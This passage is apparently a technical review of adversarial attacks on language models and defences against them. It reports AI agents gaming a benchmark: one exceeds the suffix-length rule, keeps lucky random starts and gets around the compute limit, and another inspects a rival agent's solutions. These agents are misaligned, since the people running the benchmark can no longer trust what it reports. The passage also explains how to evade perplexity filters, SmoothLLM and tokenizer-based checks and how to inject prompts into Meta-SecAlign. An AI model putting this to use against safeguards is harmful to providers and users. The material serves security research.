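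On Vicuna, after 60 seconds per request, PGD had a success rate of 87%, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. Geisler and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, which is a generous standard. They also ran PGD on 25 requests at once and divided the time among them.

ADC, from 2024, runs several mixtures in parallel and narrows them as the model gets more of the target tokens right. It keeps 2ʷ tokens per position, where *w* is a running average of how many target tokens the model still gets wrong. Each position can mix 1,024 tokens when *w* is ten, eight when it is three, and one when it is zero.

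In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps an adjustable embedding for each position, finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient at that token, and uses it to update the adjustable embedding. They designed it for harmless uses, such as finding a prompt that makes an image generator imitate a given picture. Its eight-token prompts worked nearly as well as those from a tool that used up to 77 tokens.

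### Trial and error

The simplest gradient-free search is hill-climbing. The attacker starts with random tokens, changes one or a few of them at random, and runs the model. If the loss falls, say from 11.9 to 11.6, the attacker keeps the change. If it rises, the attacker undoes the change and tries another. This requires the loss but no backward pass. *Claudini* tests a version of Best-of-N that works this way. RAILS, from 2026, is another random search method. BEAST, which the next section covers, also uses no gradients, but it picks tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

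### Ten random tokens from a suffix of fifteen

*Claudini* compares the methods on a task with no harmful content. The researchers draw ten tokens at random from a model's vocabulary, and each method has to find 15 input tokens that make the model write exactly those ten. The input tokens are not appended to a request. Real jailbreak targets can make the search easier, because a phrase like "Sure, here is" is already fairly likely or because some words are related to the topic. Random targets lack these advantages, so the result depends on the quality of the search.

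Each attack gets 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers count two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. For a model with seven billion parameters and 25 tokens in all, ignoring the chat format, the budget covers about 286,000 forward passes. This is enough for about 555 rounds of GCG with 512 candidates each. It is also enough for about 71,000 PGD updates, since each update needs one forward pass, one backward pass and another forward pass to test the real tokens.

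The scores below are average losses on new random targets across five models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten target tokens, but the reported values look like averages per token. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give a sum of 119 or an average of 11.9, and weak methods scored close to 11.9 on Qwen. If the values are averages per token, a loss of 4.43 means a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token.

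The researchers also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings. They gave each method 100 trials on Qwen, then ran the full test on the 12 tuned versions that performed best.

| Method | Family | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT (2019) | Discrete | 8.23 | – |
| AutoPrompt | Discrete | 9.24 | – |
| GCG | Discrete | 4.43 | 3.26 |
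| MAC | Discrete | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG | Discrete | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| I-GCG, gradient scaling only | Discrete | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| GBDA | Continuous | 11.01 | – |
| PEZ | Continuous | 11.21 | – |
| PGD | Continuous | 4.44 | – |
| ADC | Continuous | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| Best-of-N | Gradient-free | 15.73 | – |
| Best agent-designed methods | Continuous | – | 1.85 |

With default settings, only seven of the other 32 methods beat GCG. The best of them, I-GCG with gradient scaling only, averaged 3.23. Tuning alone brought GCG to 3.26, almost the same. A paper that compares a new method with untuned GCG can therefore report a large improvement that a few days of tuning GCG would also have produced.

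The newer ideas have some value of their own, because I-GCG and MAC still beat GCG after all three were tuned. But tuning on one model can also make results worse. ADC improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen, the model used for tuning, but got worse on the other four. TAO came second among the untuned methods, but tuning made its average slightly worse, at 3.46.

PGD and GCG performed about equally well with the same amount of computation, although PGD made tens of thousands of small updates and GCG made a few hundred carefully tested swaps. Geisler and colleagues also found the two similarly strong, but reported that PGD was up to ten times faster. *Claudini* doesn't show this advantage, perhaps because it counts operations, while Geisler and colleagues measured time on a GPU.

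Best-of-N and RAILS (13.01) scored poorly, whereas Hofer and colleagues' attack did just as well when random tokens replaced GCG's gradient shortlist. The targets probably explain the difference. Many inputs can lead an assistant to write "I will send the email", but hardly any lead it to write ten unrelated tokens, so a random search may never find one. Hofer and colleagues' version also tested many random swaps per round and kept the best.

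Some methods did badly because the test leaves out what they were designed for. SlotGCG, which averaged 11.24, mainly works by placing tokens at chosen points inside a request, but this test has no request. COLD-Attack, which tries to produce fluent text, came last with 17.77. These scores are weak evidence of how well either method jailbreaks a chatbot.

### Agents that write the search algorithm

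The agents in *Claudini* write programs that search for attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves. An agent starts with the code and results of all 33 methods and a script that scores new ones. It reads the results so far, writes a new method, runs it on a GPU, looks at the loss and repeats the process.

In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 100 such experiments. When progress stalled, the researchers switched its target model from Qwen to Llama 2 and then to Gemma 7B so that it wouldn't specialise in one model. Optuna had 2,500 trials across the 25 methods but could only adjust each method's settings.

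The agent's first method combined several earlier ideas and did poorly. Its sixth combined ADC's mixtures with I-GCG's gradient scaling, and already beat everything Optuna had found. Most later versions changed only the settings. One apparently structural change, summing the losses of ADC's parallel searches instead of averaging them, is equivalent to changing the learning rate. Another agent, based on Kimi K2.6, independently combined ADC with gradient scaling too, and scored about as well on Qwen (0.24 against 0.26 on new targets).

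The best new method combines two existing ones, ADC and I-GCG, with better settings. On Qwen, combining them lowered the loss more than tuning either one alone. Tuned ADC had a loss of 5.24 and tuned I-GCG 2.24, while the agent's best combination reached 0.27.

The agents had few ideas that weren't already in the library, and most of the new ones dealt with searches that get stuck. In one, the program counts the steps since its last improvement and replaces some tokens at random if the count gets too high. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged originality, because an agent could test an idea only by running a complete attack, whereas a person would check smaller things along the way.

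Two of Claude's methods share the best average, 1.85, and they also did well on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which the agent hadn't worked with. On Llama 3, the better of them had a loss of 0.40, compared with 2.01 for tuned I-GCG. But the two methods aren't the best choice for every model. On Llama 2, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, no better than GCG with its default settings (4.15) and much worse than tuned GCG (3.05), even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

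An average loss of 1.85 is still far from reliable control. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% per token. If every token had that probability, the model would write all ten in about one in a hundred million samples. By the same calculation, Qwen, where the loss was 0.27, would write all ten in about 7% of samples.

The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5 had higher losses in both conditions, 6.03 with only GCG and 1.06 with the full library. Without the library, Claude found a published method online that uses a small model to screen candidates, and downloaded a small Qwen model to do this. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

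### Gaming the score

In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and kept the lucky ones, and got around the limit on computation by starting each attack from the best suffix of the previous one. The loss on the training example fell to 0.028, but the methods were no better on new examples.

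GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within its first eight attempts. The input has 15 tokens and the target only ten, so the program can put the target in the input and search for a way to make the model repeat it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other agent's method. The researchers considered the trick valid but told the agent to drop it, because they were looking for better optimisers. In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked at the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

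The repetition shortcut also shows how far the optimisers are from the best possible answer. All of them could have used an input that contains the target and a cue to repeat it, but apart from GPT-5.5's shortcut, none of the searches found one. A person who knew what language models are good at could have written such an input by hand.

### Forcing one word on Meta-SecAlign

The researchers also tested whether optimisers that are good at forcing random tokens are good at prompt injection, a realistic attack. Their main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model based on Llama 3.3. Its developers trained it to resist prompt injection, reserving one part of the input for the user's instructions and another for untrusted text.

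The test uses 50 harmless tasks, such as rewriting an email. The attacker adds a plain instruction to the untrusted text, telling the model to print the word "Hacked", and puts 20 optimised tokens after it. The attack succeeds if the model prints the word instead of doing the user's task.

| Method | Success on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method, after tuning | 82% |
| Best method from GPT-5.5 (without the shortcut) | 92% |
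| Best methods from Claude and Kimi | 100% |

The agents had never worked with this model or with prompt injection, so their methods were not tuned to this test. On the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, Kimi's method succeeded 92% of the time and Claude's 84%.

A low loss on random tokens does not guarantee a useful attack. GPT-5.5's shortcut had the lowest loss of any agent's method, but it did worse than the best tuned earlier method on Meta-SecAlign. Making a model print one word is also much easier than making it answer a harmful request in full. A model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse, and a search that only forces the opening cannot detect the refusal.

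Many of the suffixes contained readable fragments resembling the instructions a person would write for a prompt injection. In these cases the search seems to have reproduced part of a prompt attack, and the suffix may work partly through its meaning.

When attacking Meta-SecAlign, the researchers gave the tokens to the model directly as numbers. Unlike Hofer and colleagues, they didn't discard suffixes whose tokens change when converted to text and back. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who runs the model, and one who can only plant text in an email or a web page might do worse.

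In a separate run, agents also designed attacks that got past an open-weight safety filter more often than any of the earlier methods did.

All of the agents' best methods need gradients, which the attacker has to compute on the model under attack. The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, where it used that model's own weights to search for new suffixes. *Claudini* doesn't test whether the finished suffixes would work on a closed model, and the weak transfer of GCG's suffixes to recent commercial models gives little reason to expect that they would.

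## Readable attack strings and the perplexity filter

GCG's suffixes seldom look like anything a person would type, so a provider can try to block them by rejecting any input with very strange wording, without working out what the suffixes do. Alon and Kamfonas tested such a filter in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), a month after the GCG paper came out. Other researchers then changed the search to produce ordinary-looking text.

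### Measuring how strange a text is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens x₁ to x_t, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})] )

The same number comes from multiplying the token probabilities, taking the *t*-th root and inverting it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 50 tokens. Here are two four-token texts, with invented probabilities:

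| Position | Plausible phrase | Probability | Gibberish | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.1 | maple | 0.001 |
| 2 | poem | 0.02 | }; | 0.00001 |
| 3 | about | 0.4 | kindly | 0.0001 |
| 4 | rain | 0.05 | verse | 0.00002 |

The probabilities in the first column multiply to 0.00004, which gives a perplexity of 12.6. Those in the second multiply to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives a perplexity of about 15,000.

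Perplexity is a poor measure of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The stray letter raised the score far more than reversing the opinion did. A harmful request in plain English also scores low, so a perplexity filter lets it through and the chatbot has to refuse it.

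### What the filter catches

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG against Vicuna-7B, collected 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Some prompts still had GCG's starting row of exclamation marks, which is so repetitive that their perplexity was below 18, but these prompts didn't work as attacks. All the others had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% were above 1,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used each chatbot to measure the perplexity of its own input. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. On five open models, at most 1% of the requests with GCG suffixes passed the filter.

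A long request can hide a short suffix, because perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens. Suppose 90 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3, and ten suffix tokens have an average of 9. The whole input averages 3.6, a perplexity of about 37, while the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which cuts the input into chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk has too high a perplexity. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) slides the window along one token at a time, so that a suffix can't be split across two chunks.

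Attackers exploit the averaging. *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that read both images and text, repeats the ordinary part of the prompt four times before the suffix. Without the repetition, a plain filter flagged almost all of its prompts. The repetition restored some of the attack's success.

### Honest text that looks like an attack

Alon and Kamfonas also measured the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some scored ten times as high as the attacks. The highest scores tended to come from single words or short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or non-English text.

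To address this, they also took length into account, since a request with a GCG suffix is never very short. A classifier trained on perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 working-style GCG prompts in the test set, with almost no false alarms. But it missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, because their perplexity was as low as that of ordinary text.

Jain and colleagues had no such correction. On average, their plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and their windowed filter wrongly flagged 9%. They considered these rates too high to reject flagged prompts outright, and suggested sending them to other checks instead.

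The filter can also rate attack text as less suspicious than legitimate text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested it on systems that search a document collection before answering, where an attacker had planted some of the documents. In the financial collection, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the legitimate ones. In a random pair of one planted and one legitimate document, the planted one had the higher perplexity only about 20% of the time.

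### Paraphrases, new splits and majority votes

Another defense changes the input to try to break the suffix while keeping the request intact. Jain and colleagues first had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt. ChatGPT usually dropped the suffix, and the success rate on Vicuna and Guanaco fell to about what it was with no attack. But it sometimes answered ordinary prompts instead of paraphrasing them.

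They also tried splitting the same text into different tokens. Their method skips a random share of the tokenizer's merges, so that "lowest" might become "l", "o", "w" and "est" instead of "low" and "est". The characters stay the same, but the model no longer gets the tokens that the attacker optimised. Skipping 40% of merges cut GCG's success on Guanaco from 95% to 52%, but didn't help on Falcon. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because its safety training had used only normal splits. Re-splitting reduced GhostPrompt's success by less than 10%.

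*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that GCG suffixes often stop working after a few characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and runs the chatbot on all of them. A separate check classifies each reply as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies that match the majority.

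Suppose a suffix still works on 20% of altered copies. With a majority vote over seven copies, the attack succeeds only if it works on at least four, which happens 3.3% of the time if the copies are independent. But voting also helps an attack that works on most copies. A readable jailbreak that still works on 80% of copies despite the typos would succeed 96.7% of the time.

Robey and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The defence nearly eliminated GCG's successes. Another attack, PAIR, has a language model write readable jailbreaks and revise them after each failure. The defence only halved PAIR's successes on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut them by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. A later version, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), rewrites the copies in ways that preserve their meaning instead of adding typos.

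All of these defences cost something on ordinary requests. On Vicuna, the results were:

| Defence | GCG success, before and after | Cost on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 79% to 0% | Flags 15% of instructions |
| Paraphrasing | 79% to 5% | Answer quality about 10% lower |
| Re-splitting, 40% of merges skipped | 79% to 52% | Wins 47.6% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 54.4% |
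| SmoothLLM, more than six copies | 98% to under 1% | One run per copy; accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning down from 77.4% to 71.9% |

The accuracy figure for SmoothLLM comes from a run with 20 copies and 5% of characters altered. Robey and colleagues could avoid much of the accuracy loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote indicated no jailbreak. Researchers still test new attacks against these defences. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), for example, tested against a GPT-2 perplexity filter and SmoothLLM with six copies.

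### Making the search write fluently

The obvious way to get past a perplexity filter is to include perplexity in the attacker's loss, which researchers tried before GCG existed. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, tried to provoke a chatbot into toxic replies mid-conversation. The triggers from Wallace and colleagues' search had an average perplexity of about 10⁷, compared with 39 for ordinary remarks in the same conversations. Adding a loss term that rewarded probable text lowered the triggers' perplexity to about 10⁴, but they were still gibberish.

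Their third method searched for only one trigger token. It gave this token and the conversation so far to a dialogue model, which wrote several possible remarks, and toxicity classifiers picked one to send. Perplexity fell to about 160, and human judges rated these remarks the most fluent of the three kinds. According to two of the three classifiers used to score the replies, both fluent methods also provoked more toxic replies than the original gibberish.

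Adding a fluency term to GCG worked less well. Jain and colleagues used the weighted loss

L = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_perplexity

where α sets how much fluency counts. At α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With higher weights, the suffixes soon did worse than no suffix at all. The team concluded that the search couldn't satisfy both goals, and left open whether better optimisers would.

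Two teams published more successful methods within weeks, and both called them AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a well-known role-play jailbreak. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, argued that GCG's fixed-length string was the problem, because changing an early word can spoil every word after it. (This is a different Zhu from the author of PromptRobust.) Their search writes from left to right and finishes each token before starting the next. It shortlists tokens using both the gradient and the model's own predictions, then runs the model on the shortlist and scores each token by

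w × log p(target) + log p(token | text so far)

where w is the weight on the attack. Take the request for a poem about rain again, with w set to 1 and invented numbers:

| Text so far | Next token | log p(target) | log p(token) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the style | of | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| in the style | maple | −2.5 | −12.0 | −14.5 |
| in the style of a | poet | −4.0 | −3.5 | −7.5 |
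| in the style of a | pirate | −2.0 | −4.5 | −6.5 |

After "in the style", almost no other word is grammatical, so "of" scores highest although "maple" would help the attack more. After "of a", many words fit, so the attack term can determine which scores highest. The search then samples the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.

On Vicuna-7B, the resulting suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. Zhu and colleagues set their filter to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, then tested suffixes built on 25 requests against 25 new ones:

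| Method | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a fluency term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

A filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success below 60%. The team measured success by checking responses for refusal phrases, which they estimated overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

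Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, started with a hand-written jailbreak instead of a blank page. A language model produces variations on it, and a genetic algorithm breeds the best ones by exchanging sentences and words, using GCG's token-forcing loss to rank them. The hand-written original succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 2, and the evolved versions on 61%. Their perplexity on GPT-2 was 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG, and the filter stopped none of them. (GCG's perplexity differs so much between the two papers partly because Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix, with a different model.)

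BEAST (2024) samples likely next tokens from the target model's predictions, adds them to several partial suffixes, and keeps the suffixes with the lowest loss. COLD-Attack (2024) adjusts mixtures of tokens, partly for fluency, then converts them into real text. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that this conversion loses much of the precision gained in the search. This loss may have contributed to COLD-Attack's poor result in *Claudini*.

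### Fluency, success and faithfulness

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD) gets its candidate tokens from a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of only adding to the end. GCD starts with 80 blanks and gives the diffusion model a description of the request. In each round, the diffusion model proposes likely tokens for some of the positions and drafts the rest of the text. GCD then uses the target model to compute the loss for each draft and keeps the best change. The attacker needs the target's output probabilities but not its weights.

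Turbal and colleagues designed GCD to avoid three failures that tend to trade off against each other. The text can be gibberish, which a filter catches. The model can refuse, or it can comply with a request that is no longer the one the attacker wanted answered. They call this last failure the *jailbreak tax*. For instance, an attacker who wants a poem about rain from the chatbot trained to refuse poems might ask why poets like rain instead. The chatbot would answer willingly but wouldn't write the poem. GCG avoids the jailbreak tax because it keeps the request word for word, while methods that rewrite the whole prompt, such as PAIR, often don't avoid it.

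The team tested 48 harmful requests on four open models, with up to an hour of search for each attack. The filter's threshold let through 90% of ordinary prompts.

| Model | GCG | GCG with filter | PAIR | Liu's AutoDAN | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 0% | 25% | 92% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 0% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

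The filter made no difference to PAIR, AutoDAN or GCD. A second judge rated how fully each response served the harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3 8B, GCD scored 0.72 and AutoDAN 0.16, but on Qwen AutoDAN scored slightly higher, at 0.81 to GCD's 0.78.

GCD's advantage over GCG on Llama 3 is probably smaller than the table suggests. The team ran compressed versions of the models to save memory, and GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 0% to 25% without the compression. GCD also builds a pool of at least eight prompts that look successful and has another language model choose the best. All four models predate 2025, and Mistral answered half of the requests without any attack. Still, GCD shows that the conflict Jain and colleagues saw between fluency and success came largely from the optimiser.

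### Attacks compared at equal fluency

Perplexity scores from different language models aren't comparable, so two papers can both report "low perplexity" and mean different things. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko and colleagues replace the neural network with a table of counts. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, or bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of text. If "about" occurs 100,000 times and "rain" follows it 300 times, the probability of "rain" after "about" is 0.003. The usual formula then gives the perplexity from these probabilities. The result doesn't depend on any chatbot, and anyone can see which pair raised a text's perplexity.

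Researchers adapted well-known attacks to stay under one perplexity limit and compared how much computation each used. Success rates against modern safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported. Token searches such as GCG clearly beat attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful attacks relied on rare token pairs, including some typical of program code or Reddit posts.

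This doesn't contradict the results from GCD. A bigram limit checks only neighbouring tokens, so a string can pass without making sense as a whole, and GCG can still choose from many strings. A neural model takes all the earlier text into account, so a string that scores well under it will usually be readable.

### From token search to prompt attack

Zhu's AutoDAN rediscovered several jailbreaks that people use, although it was given no examples of them. Its search scored text only on how probable it was and how likely it made the model to begin its reply by agreeing. Some of the resulting suffixes set the request in a fictional world. Others called for the answer in Korean or as program code, or added many detailed instructions about format.

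The readable suffixes also transferred better to other models. Built on Vicuna-7B alone, they drew harmful answers from GPT-3.5 in 59% of cases and from GPT-4 in 29%, despite Microsoft's content filters. GCG's suffixes succeeded in 13% and 0% of cases. A likely reason for the gap is that different chatbots respond to a role-play in much the same way, whereas the effect of a string of fragments depends more on the details of one network. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers may have helped both methods, but it can't explain the gap between them.

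Mehrabi and colleagues' triggers also worked through their content. The attack was strongest when the classifiers picked the most toxic remark and weakest when they picked the least toxic, so the chatbot was partly returning the abuse it received. Liu's AutoDAN started with a prompt attack and only improved its wording.

A strict fluency limit seems to push token searches this way because text to which a good language model assigns high probability nearly always means something, and chatbots are trained to act on meaning. The result is close to a prompt attack written by a program. Perplexity can't distinguish it from an ordinary request any better than it could distinguish Alon and Kamfonas's 23 hand-written jailbreaks, so a defender has to judge the content of the request.

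## Same text, different tokens: adversarial tokenization

The attacks described so far change a request or add text to it. An attacker can also keep every character the same and change only where one token ends and the next begins. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) showed that this alone can make small open chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse.

### How many ways there are to split a word

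If a vocabulary contains every piece of "cat", the word can be split in four ways: "cat", "ca" + "t", "c" + "at", and "c" + "a" + "t". The word has two gaps between letters, and each gap either is a token boundary or isn't, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. A 100-character request therefore has up to about 6 × 10²⁹ splits.

"Lowest" has five gaps between its letters and therefore at most 32 splits. Real vocabularies don't contain every piece, so the true number is lower. If the vocabulary holds the word's six letters plus "lo", "low", "es" and "est", "low" and "est" can each be written in three ways, which makes nine valid splits.

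The tokenizer always picks the same one of the nine tokenizations, called the canonical one, so the model is trained on almost nothing else. But someone who runs the model can skip the tokenizer and directly feed in the numbers for "lo", "w", "es" and "t", which still spell "lowest".

### Do models understand the other splits?

Geh and colleagues measure the distance from one split of a text to another by counting the tokens in the second that aren't in the first. Going from "low" + "est" to "lo" + "w" + "est" adds two new tokens, "lo" and "w", so the distance is 2. Splitting the word into single letters gives a distance of 6.

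They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 128 splits of each question at every distance from the canonical split. They counted the option with the highest probability, out of four, as the model's answer. Three small models, Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), got gradually fewer questions right as the distance grew, with little loss of accuracy for splits close to the canonical one.

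Fifteen questions is a small test, but *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 20 benchmarks. When the text was split at random, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When it was split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

An unusual split can even improve a model's performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100" + "000" + "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

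Models probably learn to read odd splits because ordinary text already contains many word fragments. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so a model has to learn something about spelling to connect the two words. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) describes earlier work which found that the network's first few layers gather the pieces of a word at its last token, and that the result is close to the embedding the word would have had as one token.

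The model doesn't read oddly split text as normal, though. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other correctly spelled but oddly split, and asked which was misspelled. It was right 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet it repeated oddly split words correctly 92.0% of the time. It seems to recognise the words but take them for typos.

### Searching for a split that avoids a refusal

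Geh and colleagues first sampled random splits of a single harmful request to see whether unusual splits affect refusals. The canonical split usually drew the least harmful replies. As splits differed more from the canonical one, Llama 3's replies became more harmful and then less so, perhaps because the most extreme splits also obscured the request. OLMo 2's replies kept getting more harmful.

Their attack, AdvTok, replaces random sampling with a greedy search. It has the same kind of goal as GCG, a reply that opens by agreeing, but the only thing it can change is the split. In each round, it looks at neighbouring splits, which are those at a distance of 2, and moves to the one that makes the target sequence most probable. Take the chatbot trained to refuse poems, a request that contains "poem about rain", and the target "Sure, here is a poem about rain" (all numbers invented):

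| Split | Log probability of the target |
|---|---|
| poem + about + rain (current) | −9.0 |
| p + oem + about + rain | −7.5 |
| poem + ab + out + rain | −8.6 |
| poem + about + ra + in | −9.3 |

The search moves to "p" + "oem" and then examines the neighbours of that split. A chain of such steps can connect any two splits of a text, but a greedy search can get stuck before it finds the best one. To save time, Geh and colleagues tested only 128 randomly chosen neighbours per round. They started from a random split because starting from the canonical one gave worse results.

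They used the attack in three settings. The main one was jailbreaking. They compared AdvTok with GCG, with Liu's AutoDAN, and with FFA, which puts the request into fixed templates that supply an innocent-sounding purpose. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies, and the table gives the share that got its highest harmfulness score on AdvBench requests:

| Attack | Llama 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
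| None | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GCG | 7.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| AutoDAN | 3.4% | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| FFA | 1.2% | 2.6% | 24.3% |
| AdvTok | 23.7% | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN and AdvTok together | 6.2% | 43.5% | 55.1% |

AdvTok was by far the best single attack on Llama 3, but AutoDAN beat it on the other two models. Because AdvTok changes only how text is split into tokens, an attacker can also apply it to another attack's text. Adding it to AutoDAN tripled AutoDAN's success rate on OLMo 2, but on Llama 3 the combination did worse than AdvTok alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks, in which case AutoDAN's wording would itself trigger a refusal.

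The comparison is a little unfair to GCG, which ran for 100 rounds instead of the original 500. AdvTok was also limited, because it skipped most neighbouring tokenizations.

In the prompt-injection setting, the attacker adds an instruction to a harmless request that tells the model to print an offensive sentence. The user's text keeps its canonical split, and only the added instruction is split in a non-canonical way. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and sentence, the non-canonical splits raised the attack's success rate on all three models. In the remaining setting, non-canonical splits could also help harmful text get past classifiers that screen it.

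### Who can submit tokens

Most hosted chatbots accept only text and run their own tokenizer on it. This produces the canonical split, so the attack fails. Geh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their search also needs output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

A service that accepts token numbers could convert them to text and tokenize that text again. Geh and colleagues warn that this can lose information, because some vocabularies contain different tokens that decode to the same text. Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs, including two tokens for the letter "q".

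If a service accepts token numbers and uses them unchanged, an attacker may be able to use random splits instead of the search. Wolf and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 7B. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens to a harmful prompt produced an unsafe reply in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 40.0% for AdvTok and none for the canonical split.

In practice, this mostly limits the attack to models that attackers run themselves. Someone with this access can also fine-tune a model until it stops refusing, so the attack adds little to what they could already do. It is more useful as a test of how much a model's refusals depend on the form of a request.

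The same conversion can change the tokens of a GCG suffix, so researchers often check that the tokens stay the same. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for testing attacks, reports that earlier code checked the suffix alone and missed merges with the text around it. If a request ends in "rain" and the suffix starts with "y", the model may receive the single token "rainy". Correcting this and similar errors raised measured success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same attacks and weights.

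### Changing the split by editing the text

An attacker who can submit only text, not token sequences, can still change how the text is split, but only by changing the text itself. Inserting a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, between the "lo" and the "w" of "low" prevents the tokenizer from merging the two pieces. Replacing the "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter has a similar effect, because the computer stores it as a different character and the word no longer matches the vocabulary entry "low". These edits remain when the service tokenizes the text because they are part of it.

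Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tried such edits on seven open models, using ten base prompts and up to five variants of each edit. Averaged over the models, zero-width characters succeeded in 54.2% of attempts and look-alike letters from other scripts in up to 58.7%. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Invisible and control characters | Look-alike letters | Reordered letters, broken-up words, odd spaces |
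|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 92% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28% | 26% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 10% | 32% |

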